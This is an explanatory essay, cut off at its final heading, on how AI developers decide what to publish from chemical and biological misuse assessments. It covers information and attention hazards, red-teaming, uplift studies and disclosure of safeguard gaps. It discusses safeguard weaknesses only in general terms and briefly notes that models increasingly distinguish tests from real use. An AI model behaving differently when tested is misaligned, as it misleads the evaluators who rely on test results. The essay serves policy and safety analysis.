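# Deciding what to publish from assessments of chemical and biological misuse of AI

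## What is a chemical or biological risk assessment of AI, and what makes parts of it sensitive?

A chemical or biological risk assessment of an AI system is a structured judgement of how likely it is that someone could misuse the system to make or use a chemical or biological weapon, how severe the harm would be, and what evidence supports those answers. The system may be a general chatbot or an AI-enabled biological tool, which is a specialised model trained on biological data, for example to design proteins. Developers usually assess new models before release and use the results to decide what safeguards they need. In 2025, several large developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific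 review with contributions from more than 100 experts.

An assessment of this kind is partly a study of how an attack might work, so whoever writes one has to decide who may read it. The assessment contains quite different kinds of material, so the decision can differ from part to part.

### An invented assessment

Larch is a fictional developer, and Larch 4 is its new chatbot. Larch wants to know whether the chatbot would enable people to build a weapon they could not otherwise build. It cannot ask volunteers to build one, so it picks a harmless laboratory task that is about as hard and measures how much the chatbot helps with that. It also writes 300 questions for the chatbot to answer, pays six specialists to try to get dangerous help out of it, and asks a panel of nine experts to score the risks.

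An actor category is a class of possible attackers with similar levels of skill, money and organisation. A threat model describes who might attack, by what route, and which AI capability would help. A "fully specified" threat model also gives the detailed steps. A scoring factor is a property that the panel rates.

| Part | What Larch's document contains | What an attacker could take from it |
|---|---|---|
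| Research question | Does Larch 4 help untrained people complete a hard laboratory task? | Nothing |
| Actor categories | A lone novice, a small trained group, a state programme | Very little |
| Threat model | A one-page outline, plus an annex with every step | Little from the outline; a plan from the annex |
| Test method | A question set, an adversarial exercise and a trial with 80 volunteers | Little, at this level of detail |
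| Test items | The 300 questions, with correct answers | It varies: some answers are useful in themselves |
| Expert panel | Nine people, their fields and their names | Nothing technical, but the names of people who have read the annex |
| Scoring factors | Severity of harm, skill needed, availability of the tool | Very little |
| Scores | A rating from 1 to 5 for every route on every factor | A ranking of the routes that look most promising |
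| Overall risk level | "Moderate" | Very little |
| Safeguards and their weaknesses | A filter on dangerous requests, and one kind of request that it misses | A way in, until Larch closes the gap |

Larch has to decide part by part what to publish. Publishing the whole document would release the annex, and withholding all of it would hide the research question and the one-word risk level, which no attacker could use and which governments and other researchers very much want. Sometimes Larch has to split a part in two. For example, it can safely disclose that it runs a filter, but not where the filter fails.

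Whether part of an assessment is sensitive depends on what the tests find as well as on the type of content. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, advises evaluators to generally name the models they tested. It makes an exception where the results show that a particular model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise the risk. Larch therefore cannot make every publication decision before it runs its tests.

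Developers already split their documents this way. In November 2026 OpenAI described an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous ideas out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the passage. OpenAI published the set-up, the number of experts and their overall verdict that the model did poorly at coming up with new threats. It kept the specific findings inside the testing group, saying that publishing them could draw attention to harmful insights, so readers can't check the evidence behind the verdict.

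### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies

Larch used three kinds of test, and most published assessments draw on at least one of them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which evaluators score a model. Evaluators can easily repeat it and use it to compare models, but a score means little without a human score for comparison. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the model scored about 61% on one set of difficult laboratory questions, compared with 21.6% for experts. The model's score excludes questions it refused to answer, so it measures what the model knows rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

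In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and try to get harmful help from the model, changing their approach as they go. In a 2024 taxonomy of biological tests, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarks by this interaction, and says the method is used to test safeguards and explore new risks. The interaction also makes the results awkward to publish, since nobody knows beforehand what will turn up.

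An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model, usually by giving one group the model and the other only ordinary tools such as internet search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should centre on this comparison, because what matters is how much more harm a person could cause with a model than with conventional tools. A model can score highly on a benchmark and still provide very little uplift if a determined person could have found the same answers elsewhere, or if the hard part of the task is the laboratory work rather than the knowledge.

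Uplift studies are also the hardest of the three to run. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a realistic one could break national security law or the treaties that ban these weapons, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks instead, as Larch did. The early studies found little or no effect, but they had small samples and participants who may not have resembled real attackers. A later study, using a newer model without the relevant safeguards, found that the model helped substantially on stand-in tasks.

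Larch could probably include the harmless stand-in task in the public version in full. But its whole conclusion depends on the argument that success at this task is evidence about the dangerous one, and that argument requires saying how the two tasks resemble each other. The Frontier Model Forum would keep detailed interpretation of this kind among trusted experts, so public readers may not get to inspect the argument.

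### Who produces assessments, and where they appear

Developers write most of these assessments and publish them mainly in model reports, which describe a model's tests and risks. The companies call these reports "system cards" or "model cards". The biological part is often long. In Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, it covers expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests that correspond to two threat models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for capability tests, safeguards and threat modelling, which roughly match the divisions in Larch's table.

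A model report can also name categories of attacker and give a verdict on each in a couple of sentences, without describing how to make a weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

Government institutes also test models. The UK and US AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 and published a report on it. The report is one of eighteen public documents in the Frontier Model Forum's list of biological evaluations from 2023 and 2024. The list also includes a red-team study by RAND, an American research organisation, and academic papers that introduce new benchmarks. Independent evaluators such as SecureBio work under arrangements with developers. SecureBio tested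 GPT-6.2 Astra before release, gave OpenAI a report, and later published a summary and a full technical report.

Some researchers review the assessments that developers publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares how transparent and verifiable the system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, without testing the models. Reviews like this depend entirely on what the developers chose to publish.

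### Information hazards and attention hazards

The danger in Larch's annex is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom deliberately limits the definition to true information, so if one of Larch's 300 answers is wrong, publishing it may be embarrassing or misleading, but it is not an information hazard.

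The definition is also very wide, since almost any fact could help somebody do something bad. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* and narrow the idea to an "information hazard of concern". Information qualifies only if someone could misapply it with little or no modification and the result would be a significant threat with broad consequences, for instance to public health, agriculture or national security. They wrote the framework at RAND, partly to decide whether RAND should publish the hazardous information that its own biosecurity research generates.

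Calling something an information hazard gives people a reason to think before sharing it, but does not establish that they should suppress it. Bostrom catalogues the harms and leaves others to weigh them against the benefits. He also says that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. People who use the term as a synonym for "secret" skip the step of weighing harms against benefits.

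The risk of publishing Larch's table of scores is less obvious than the risk of publishing the annex. The table contains no instructions, and each route in it may already be in the open literature, but it ranks the routes. Bostrom calls this risk an attention hazard, in which publication points an attacker to a possibility they would otherwise have overlooked or not pursued.

The Frontier Model Forum applies the term to reports on AI in particular. It worries that by raising awareness of how AI might be misused to create or deploy biological threats, a safety report could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Depending on the results, it says, evaluators may want to withhold even the sub-field of biology they tested. It is also wary of describing the extra techniques that made a model perform better. According to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the Forum posts material on AI and biological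 threats there only after domain experts have reviewed it.

### Safety, trade secrets and reputation

Suppose that Larch publishes its document with a black bar over the 300 questions. This is a redaction, the removal of specific content from a document that is otherwise public. Why is the bar there? Some of the answers might teach an attacker something. Or Larch may have paid a contractor a great deal for the questions and does not want a rival to get them for free. It is also possible that the questions are poor, and that any competent biologist would notice within minutes. The bar looks the same in each case, and all of these things can be true at once. (There is a duller reason too: a model that meets the questions in training will score too well on them afterwards.)

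Bostrom names a separate hazard for each motive for withholding information. Information that strengthens an adversary is an "enemy hazard", information that a competing firm could exploit is an "intellectual property hazard", and facts that would damage someone's reputation are an "embarrassment hazard". Only the first concerns public safety. Companies can legitimately withhold information to protect trade secrets, but that is a different reason from preventing a mass-casualty attack, and they have an obvious incentive to present commercial secrecy as a safety measure.

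Even careful guidance mixes the reasons for withholding information. In a single sentence, the Frontier Model Forum cites misuse risks, proprietary concerns and attention hazards as reasons to keep the specifics of training data private, though it is at least open about the commercial reason. Readers usually can't tell how much each reason contributed to a particular redaction.

No company says it withholds findings to protect its reputation, so the best evidence about this motive comes from cases where a company published embarrassing findings anyway. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in its own risk report, that the filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict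 it had reached in February. The disclosure is much more useful to critics and competitors than to attackers, who gain little from learning about a gap that has since closed. A less forthcoming company could have left the episode out and called the omission a security measure, and outsiders would not have known.

Bostrom, who takes the dangers of information seriously, warns that secrecy has often served special interests and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on it. In AI assessments, the insider is often the company that sells the model.

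### Who might see what

Larch can share details that it withholds from the public with restricted audiences outside the company. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance has a first tier for the public and two for restricted audiences, trusted networks and private disclosure. Vetted experts can check whether the panel's reasoning holds up, and other developers can check whether their own models have the same weakness. Government agencies can compare the findings with classified information, which matters because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, much of the relevant data is classified, particularly on the use of AI by states. Some material, like the findings of OpenAI's two experts, may never leave the assessing team.

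Which of these audiences should see more depends on the reason for secrecy. Larch might show its question set to a government institute but never to a rival, because the secrecy is meant to guard against rivals. For an unrepaired weakness, the Frontier Model Forum would give the full details only to those who need them to act, such as the model's developer and perhaps national security bodies. It would tell a wider circle of trusted experts that some model has a weakness, but not which model or how to exploit it.

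The public is also a mixed audience, and some people in it can use technical detail. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's verdict from public evidence alone, so Anthropic did not have to vet the reviewers. The review finds that most of the verdict rests on the model's failures in red-teaming with experts and non-experts.

A fact can also become safer to share widely over time. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. One was that an early variant, with a layer of its safeguards switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests in a test where earlier pre-release models had refused every one. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all the requests, and released the model on 17 November. SecureBio published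 the refusal rates from before and after the repair on 2 December, when there was little safety reason left to withhold them.

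## What is gained by publishing these assessments?

Larch could avoid all of these decisions by publishing nothing. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case against doing that in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for how developers report their chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They argue that publication exposes mistakes, lets evaluators learn from each other, helps governments judge how worried to be, gives defenders time, and makes it harder for a company to pass off weak evidence as strong. Developers have now published enough assessments to check most of these claims against cases.

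### Finding mistakes

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and said the model could not meaningfully help a novice make a weapon, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills it could not replace. A month later, Righetti (2024) examined the evidence for this claim in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI had not finished its laboratory study, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti reasoned that such a test supports the claim only if it is clearly easier than helping a real novice and the model clearly fails it.

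On the first test, which involves troubleshooting written laboratory procedures, the final model scored 81%. OpenAI gave no human score, but the researchers who created the test had published one: experts with internet search got about 79%. OpenAI gave no expert score for the second test either, so readers could not tell whether the model's 69% was a failure. On the third, the model scored 39%, well below the experts' 60%, but Righetti doubted that the test had much to do with weapons. (Righetti's employer at the time had funded the first and third tests.) Righetti concluded only that these tests could not settle whether o1-preview was dangerous, and that OpenAI might not know either.

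The most damaging part of this critique depended on one number from a public paper. Righetti also credited OpenAI with publishing enough to make the analysis possible, and said other companies' safety claims were much harder to check. Awkwardly, the more open developers therefore attract more of the criticism.

Google DeepMind left out the same kind of comparison the following year. Its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores only with those of other Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added published scores from human experts to the same chart. The model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test.

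An outside review can also be useful when it agrees with the developer. MCNAIR accepted Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons, but pointed out that the verdict may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten people, with only three giving feedback on the chemical side. MCNAIR also estimated that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the resources the model had, which could make the model look weaker than it is. Anthropic could check this by giving the model more resources.

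### Reusing and comparing tests

Once a benchmark is public, other teams can run it. Human experts use specialised software for the third of OpenAI's tests, and Righetti worried that o1-preview might have done better with the same help. The US AI Safety Institute had already tried giving models such tools and saw no clear effect on that test, which is some evidence against Righetti's worry.

In another case, retesting uncovered progress that the developer's own results had hidden. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a SecureBio benchmark about solving laboratory problems. OpenAI had used a format with one right answer per question. SecureBio later ran both models in a harder format, where they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have hit its ceiling. They could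 spot this because OpenAI had said which format it used. (SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.)

Private tests are much less useful to other teams than published ones. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers and found that outsiders rarely know how one company's model would perform on another's tests, apart from a few public benchmarks that nearly all the models had mastered. Simula similarly notes that some headline results in Anthropic's 2026 system card depend on internal methods or set-ups that the public cannot use. Another team can copy the design of a private test from a description, but it can't repeat the measurement.

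Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, complained that the field lacked mature and transparent methods. They tabulated four published studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. One had no comparison with ordinary internet use. Anthropic's study of Claude 3 did not give the number of participants or their expertise, and RAND's did not name the models it tested. The same contractor was involved in three of the four studies, so they were less independent than a reader might assume.

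### Too much caution and too little

McCaslin and colleagues say that published evidence helps governments and other outsiders avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. Peppin and colleagues were worried about too much caution. They concluded that the chatbots of the time posed no immediate biological risk, and that the available science did not support popular fears about them.

Newer models made that conclusion outdated within months. The paper first appeared in December 2024, and its final version came out at a conference in June 2025. In between, OpenAI said in spring that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because, as it later explained, it could no longer confidently rule out such help. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons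 Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) at RAND took the opposite view to the paper's, that existing models could already guide a motivated user. The paper's complaint about transparency still held in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues found that evaluators reported results in varying detail, or withheld them entirely because they were sensitive.

In a published trial, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt basic laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with access to AI models and the rest with only the internet. The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete all three core tasks. Righetti, who helped run the trial and wrote about it for METR in 2026, says the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also showed how well novices do without AI, which people had disagreed about, and later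 trials can use this as a baseline.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved notably closer together once they knew the trial's results. They also saw each other's forecasts, so the convergence can't be attributed to the results alone.

This trial should not reassure readers about today's models, because it tested models from mid-2025 and developers launched four new leading models while it was running. The critique *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices were the wrong people to study, since experts matter more and AI will help them first. Critics can make that argument because the trial's design is public.

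Even if developers published everything they have, the size of the risk would still be uncertain. In a box in their report, Bengio and colleagues attribute this to information hazards, classified data, and the laws and treaties that limit realistic uplift studies and can also apply to publishing the results. They write that the resulting gap in the evidence worsens an already substantial uncertainty.

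Governments shouldn't expect publication to give them a firm number. But no treaty stops a developer from reporting how many people took part in a study, and readers need to know this to judge how seriously to take the result.

### Time to prepare

In June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said some successors to o3 would probably reach the company's high-risk level, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Later that year, as a precaution, OpenAI treated two new systems as having reached that level and switched on the matching safeguards for the first time.

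The warning gave other people a few months' notice at most. That may not be long enough to build new defences from scratch, since Righetti thinks the filters developers now use probably took teams of engineers months to develop. McCaslin and colleagues think early notice is most valuable for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer usually can't withdraw such a model after finding it is dangerous.

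It is unclear how much health agencies, or anyone else outside OpenAI, did with the company's warning, so the case for this benefit rests more on reasoning than on a known success. The benefit also requires disclosing little, since Heidecke needed no technical detail to give the warning.

### Weak evidence presented as strong

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain in their reports why high scores were compatible with safety. For example, OpenAI did not explain why it thought o3 still fell short of the dangerous level after the model matched or beat human experts on three biological tests. Google DeepMind did not say what result would have changed its conclusion.

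Soon afterwards, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman noted that these three companies and xAI now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. There is no sign that the criticism caused the change, and the models had improved in the meantime. Stein-Perlman doubts that test results do much to influence companies' decisions or inform governments. If that is right, better reports would help less than their advocates hope.

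McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the danger of misleading safety claims with scandals from other industries. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

The Merck case applies fairly well to AI. The company presented real data misleadingly, and a rule about what to report makes that harder. The Volkswagen case applies less well because the company rigged the test itself, so a more detailed report would only have contained more misleading numbers. Researchers exposed the deception by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is for outsiders to test the model, which reporting cannot replace. An AI developer could also publish misleading results in good faith, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and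 colleagues.

Both comparisons also suggest more dishonesty than the reviews of AI assessments have found. The reviewers found missing human scores and unexplained conclusions, not faked data. McCaslin and colleagues themselves point out that teams do this work under intense time pressure. But developers have a motive to understate the risks. Ho and Berg note that finding a serious risk means extra safeguards and delay.

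Ho and Berg also give an example of an omission that is hard to justify on safety grounds. Anthropic ran a trial in which small groups drafted attack plans with or without Claude. It was the only trial of its kind that the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed for seven companies. Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk. The group without Claude scored 25%, so the group with it would have needed 125% to reach that threshold. Anthropic did not say whether a score above 100% was possible, though knowing the maximum score would not help an attacker.

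Careful readers can find faulty reasoning in a report, but they can't learn from it what its writers didn't know. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report could not have disclosed the gap in the company's contractor filters because, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not yet noticed it.

### How much detail each benefit needs

Many of these benefits require little detail. An early warning needs only a conclusion and a rough date. Righetti's main correction relied on the name of a test and a score, and the one about o3 relied on the answer format. But readers may need to see a question to judge what a private test measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions so briefly that readers could not tell whether it tested memory or planning. Reed and colleagues think a single example, with the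 dangerous words blacked out if necessary, would help a great deal.

Some checks do need the sensitive details. Righetti pointed out that o1-preview's average on the second test could hide a very high score on one kind of threat and a low score on another, which would matter a lot for judging the risk. But a breakdown by threat would also show an attacker where the model is most useful. The public can manage with the average if someone competent and independent sees the rest. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving omitted details to a body such as a government institute and publishing that body's statement.

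Anthropic has allowed this kind of scrutiny for another risk. It gave METR, an independent evaluator, non-public material to review its argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR (2026) then said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. MCNAIR found no sign that Anthropic had asked any outside party for a similar review of its chemical and biological verdict on Mythos 5.1.

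## How could a published assessment help an attacker?

An assessment might supply a missing piece of technical knowledge or draw an attacker's attention to a possibility they had overlooked. It might show which AI model or tool is most useful for an attack, or reveal a gap in a model's safeguards. Parts that look harmless individually might be useful to an attacker in combination. The best-documented historical cases are older than AI risk assessments, so they are evidence of these dangers only by analogy.

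### Who gains from a published fact

Published knowledge is most useful to people who can apply it but could not have discovered it themselves. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls this middle range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". For example, if a museum published the firing temperature of a lost pottery glaze, a child without a kiln could not use it, and a master potter would have found it in a week of trials. An amateur who owned a kiln and had been stuck for months would gain the most. The range of people who benefit depends on the kind of information. Ready-made computer code is useful even to people with little skill, while a deep scientific insight can help experts too.

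*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) sorts attackers into three groups by their resources: laypeople with what they can buy in ordinary shops, committed individuals or small groups with some equipment, and organisations on the scale of a state. To succeed, an attacker has to get past every barrier in a series. States may be able to rebuild any data that scientists withhold, so Campbell and colleagues try to hinder only the first two groups.

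How much a published assessment helps an attacker also depends on what is already public. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reserves the label "high risk" for information that adds significantly to what is already widely available. The paper compares a dangerous project to a puzzle, where a single piece is less hazardous while many others are missing, and the most hazardous piece is the one hardest to find.

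### Technical content that fills a gap

Larch's annex and its 300 answers would mainly help the small trained group. A novice could not carry out most of the steps, and a state programme has its own specialists. Much of the content would be easy to find elsewhere, since the answers to exam-style questions are usually in textbooks.

The practical know-how that scientists seldom write down, often called tacit knowledge, is harder to find. Lewis and colleagues think it may be the hardest part to obtain. A test report can accidentally record some of it. If Larch described exactly where its 80 volunteers got stuck and which advice helped them continue, it would publish knowledge that textbooks leave out. Some of that advice might also help with the dangerous task, because the stand-in task resembles it.

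Lewis and colleagues also advise looking ahead. A fact that is useless today because it depends on an expensive technique may become useful when the technique gets cheaper, and Larch will not be able to take its document back.

### Attention drawn to an overlooked possibility

The best-known evidence for attention hazards is a message about chemical and biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote in April 1999. He said that his side had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", because the enemy kept worrying aloud about how easy they were to make. The message was on one of two computers that the Wall Street Journal reporter Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, and he described their contents in The Atlantic in 2004. The seller said the computers came from the office of al-Qaeda's military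 chief.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, which reproduces the message, dates the start of the programme to the following month. It suggests that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of a 1997 television appearance by William Cohen, then US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar to show how little of a biological agent could devastate Washington.

Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent this. But his is only one account of why al-Qaeda became interested in these weapons. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest to the 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* gives frustration with a stalled nuclear programme as one possible reason. Harmouch (2025),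 in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, describes a longstanding ambition to get weapons of mass destruction of any kind, and cites a purchase of uranium in the 1990s.

These accounts are compatible. A group that already wanted such a weapon could have learned from Western officials which kind to try. In that case the warnings only changed which kind of weapon the group pursued, but that is still an attention hazard.

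The documents are much weaker evidence that scientific publications gave al-Qaeda any capability. Atanda and colleagues write that al-Zawahiri replicated methods from scientific journals and that open literature entirely guided the programme. They conclude that detailed publications can give attackers "a blueprint or motivation". But the case, as described in the Combating Terrorism Center article they cite, supports "motivation" fairly well and hardly supports "blueprint". Al-Zawahiri attached a list of references to a message and hoped that someone could obtain them. In the same message, he recommended finding a specialist as the fastest, safest and cheapest way. The microbiologist whom al-Qaeda recruited complained about money, failed to get the organism the group wanted, and lost the job in 2000. The successor had only a bachelor's degree.

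Lewis and colleagues give an example in which the attacker was a state. When other countries publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that Western powers thought the weapons were useful. It then developed them and used them in the Second World War.

Any category of attacker can pick up an idea, since that takes no skill, but only some can act on it. In both cases, the public statements that did the damage contained no technical detail, which suggests that a warning can be harmful even if it leaves out the science.

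Larch's one-word risk level, "moderate", adds almost nothing to the frequent newspaper discussion of whether chatbots could help make weapons, so Larch need not hide it. It would be riskier to publish a specific route that few people have thought of, or a statement that some route is easy, which is what al-Zawahiri noticed. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out that, for some ideas, telling one key researcher achieves almost all the benefit of sharing and avoids most of the risk.

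### A drug-discovery model turned to toxic molecules

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, how someone might misuse drug-discovery software. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins normally used the company's AI model to look for medicines without dangerous side effects, but for the conference they had it look for toxic molecules. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software generated 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and many new substances predicted to be more toxic than a notorious existing one.

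Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published a commentary on this in 2022. They withheld some details of the method, although the journal's reviewers could see them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer drug research, says the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a tool and how many candidates it would then produce. Urbina and his colleagues did not make or test any of the molecules, so the experiment did not show that any new molecule was as toxic as the software predicted.

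Critics questioned whether the result mattered in practice. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already had enough chemical weapons without AI inventing more. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what works in theory may fail in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought a fast supply of candidates could still speed up the work. The result also provides little evidence about biology. Designing an organism that spreads from person to person is more complicated than designing a toxic molecule, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

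A novice gains nothing from a list of untested molecules, and a small group would probably do better with a weapon that others have already made. State programmes and unusually skilled groups might benefit, but they could probably have thought of generating such a list themselves. Urbina and Ekins had never considered misuse before they were invited to speak about it, and they thought of the idea soon after they began to consider it.

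Withholding the details probably protected little, because the authors published the idea, which was the important step, and a specialist could work out much of the rest. But the paper also reached people in the same business who had thought as little about misuse as its authors had, and the authors briefed the White House. Publishing looks reasonable on this evidence, though that assumes capable attackers would have thought of the idea anyway.

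### A ranking of models and tools

Suppose Larch compared five chatbots and two AI-enabled biological tools, and published a table showing which gave the most help with each stage of an attack. The table would save an attacker a lot of trial and error. Lewis and colleagues note that information can substitute for other resources, so it is most useful to attackers who are short of them. Al-Qaeda started its programme with $2,000 to $4,000 and spent some of its time on a scientist who could not provide what it needed. Low scores could also help a small group like that, by showing it which routes to skip.

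A lone novice would probably start with the most famous chatbot, and a published ranking could lead them to one with weaker safeguards. A state would need the ranking less because it could run its own comparison.

Rankings of models by general ability are easy to find and probably give a fair idea of which ones know the most science, but comparisons of how much models help with a particular kind of misuse are much harder to find. Such a comparison is most sensitive when it includes open-weight models, because developers can't monitor what people do with downloaded copies.

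### A disclosed weakness in safeguards

Disclosing a gap in a filter helps a lone novice most, and using the gap takes no laboratory skill. Campbell and colleagues expect attackers with moderate or high resources to get past such filters anyway, so disclosure would only save them time. The novice would still face every later barrier, including the laboratory work.

The effort Larch needed to find the gap suggests how easily attackers could find it themselves. If one of its six specialists came across it in an afternoon, other people probably will too. But if finding it took all six a month, publishing it would save attackers that expert work.

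Even a safeguard that works can be risky to share in full. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that researchers built to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. When the researchers screened Grover's articles with their detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. Larch at least controls its filter and can repair it, which is why rules for disclosing weaknesses usually depend on whether a repair is in place.

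### Harmless pieces that become useful together

Each part of Larch's document might pass a review on its own. The outline describes a type of attacker, the methods section names a field of science, and a table gives an average score for each topic. Another developer's report may leave out different things, so someone who reads both could perhaps work out what Larch's annex covers. All the pieces are easy to find, but an attacker needs time and knowledge to combine them. Before chatbots, that favoured states and well-organised groups.

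Chemists have faced a similar problem. Campbell and colleagues recount that researchers looked for ways to exchange data about molecules without revealing their structures, at first to protect intellectual property. The researchers found that very little information, sometimes just the molecule's mass, could give a structure away.

Campbell and colleagues also tested removing the sensitive part of a dataset before training a model on the rest. The model could still extrapolate into the missing region. They used invented data and a harmless property of real molecules, so the result does not show how well this would work for weapons. Redacting a paragraph is different from deleting training data, but it has a similar weakness, because readers can use the surrounding text to narrow down what was removed.

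### Why biology may differ from software

People who favour open publication often point to computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker, wait for a repair, and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this tends to work because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so silence would not protect users for long.

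A biological vulnerability may have no fix. Researchers have tried for decades to develop vaccines against some viruses without success. Even when a vaccine exists, manufacturing and distributing it takes longer than updating software. Knowledge of how to make a weapon may also be of little use to defenders. For example, Shevlane and Dafoe note that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

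Secrecy can still hurt defenders, as Lewis and colleagues show with a case from 2013. Scientists reported a new toxin that existing antidotes apparently did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence until someone had developed a treatment. This severely limited how many research groups could work on one. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the claim about antidotes, so secrecy had made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it had seemed. In another case, a 2001 study of pest control in mice raised fears about vaccine-resistant disease, but some experts later credited its publication with prompting work on new drugs.

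An AI assessment contains information about both weaknesses that can be fixed quickly and weaknesses that can't. Computer security's approach to publication suits the section on safeguards quite well, because Larch can change its filter for every user at once, but it suits the annex badly, because nobody can send out an update for the human immune system. A single decision to publish or withhold the whole document overlooks this difference.

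Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that a significant fraction of AI publications would harm security more than help it. Their main reason was that AI often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They were not writing about weapons assessments, and they deliberately left out benefits of publication other than security, such as holding laboratories to account.

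### Practical skill and public knowledge

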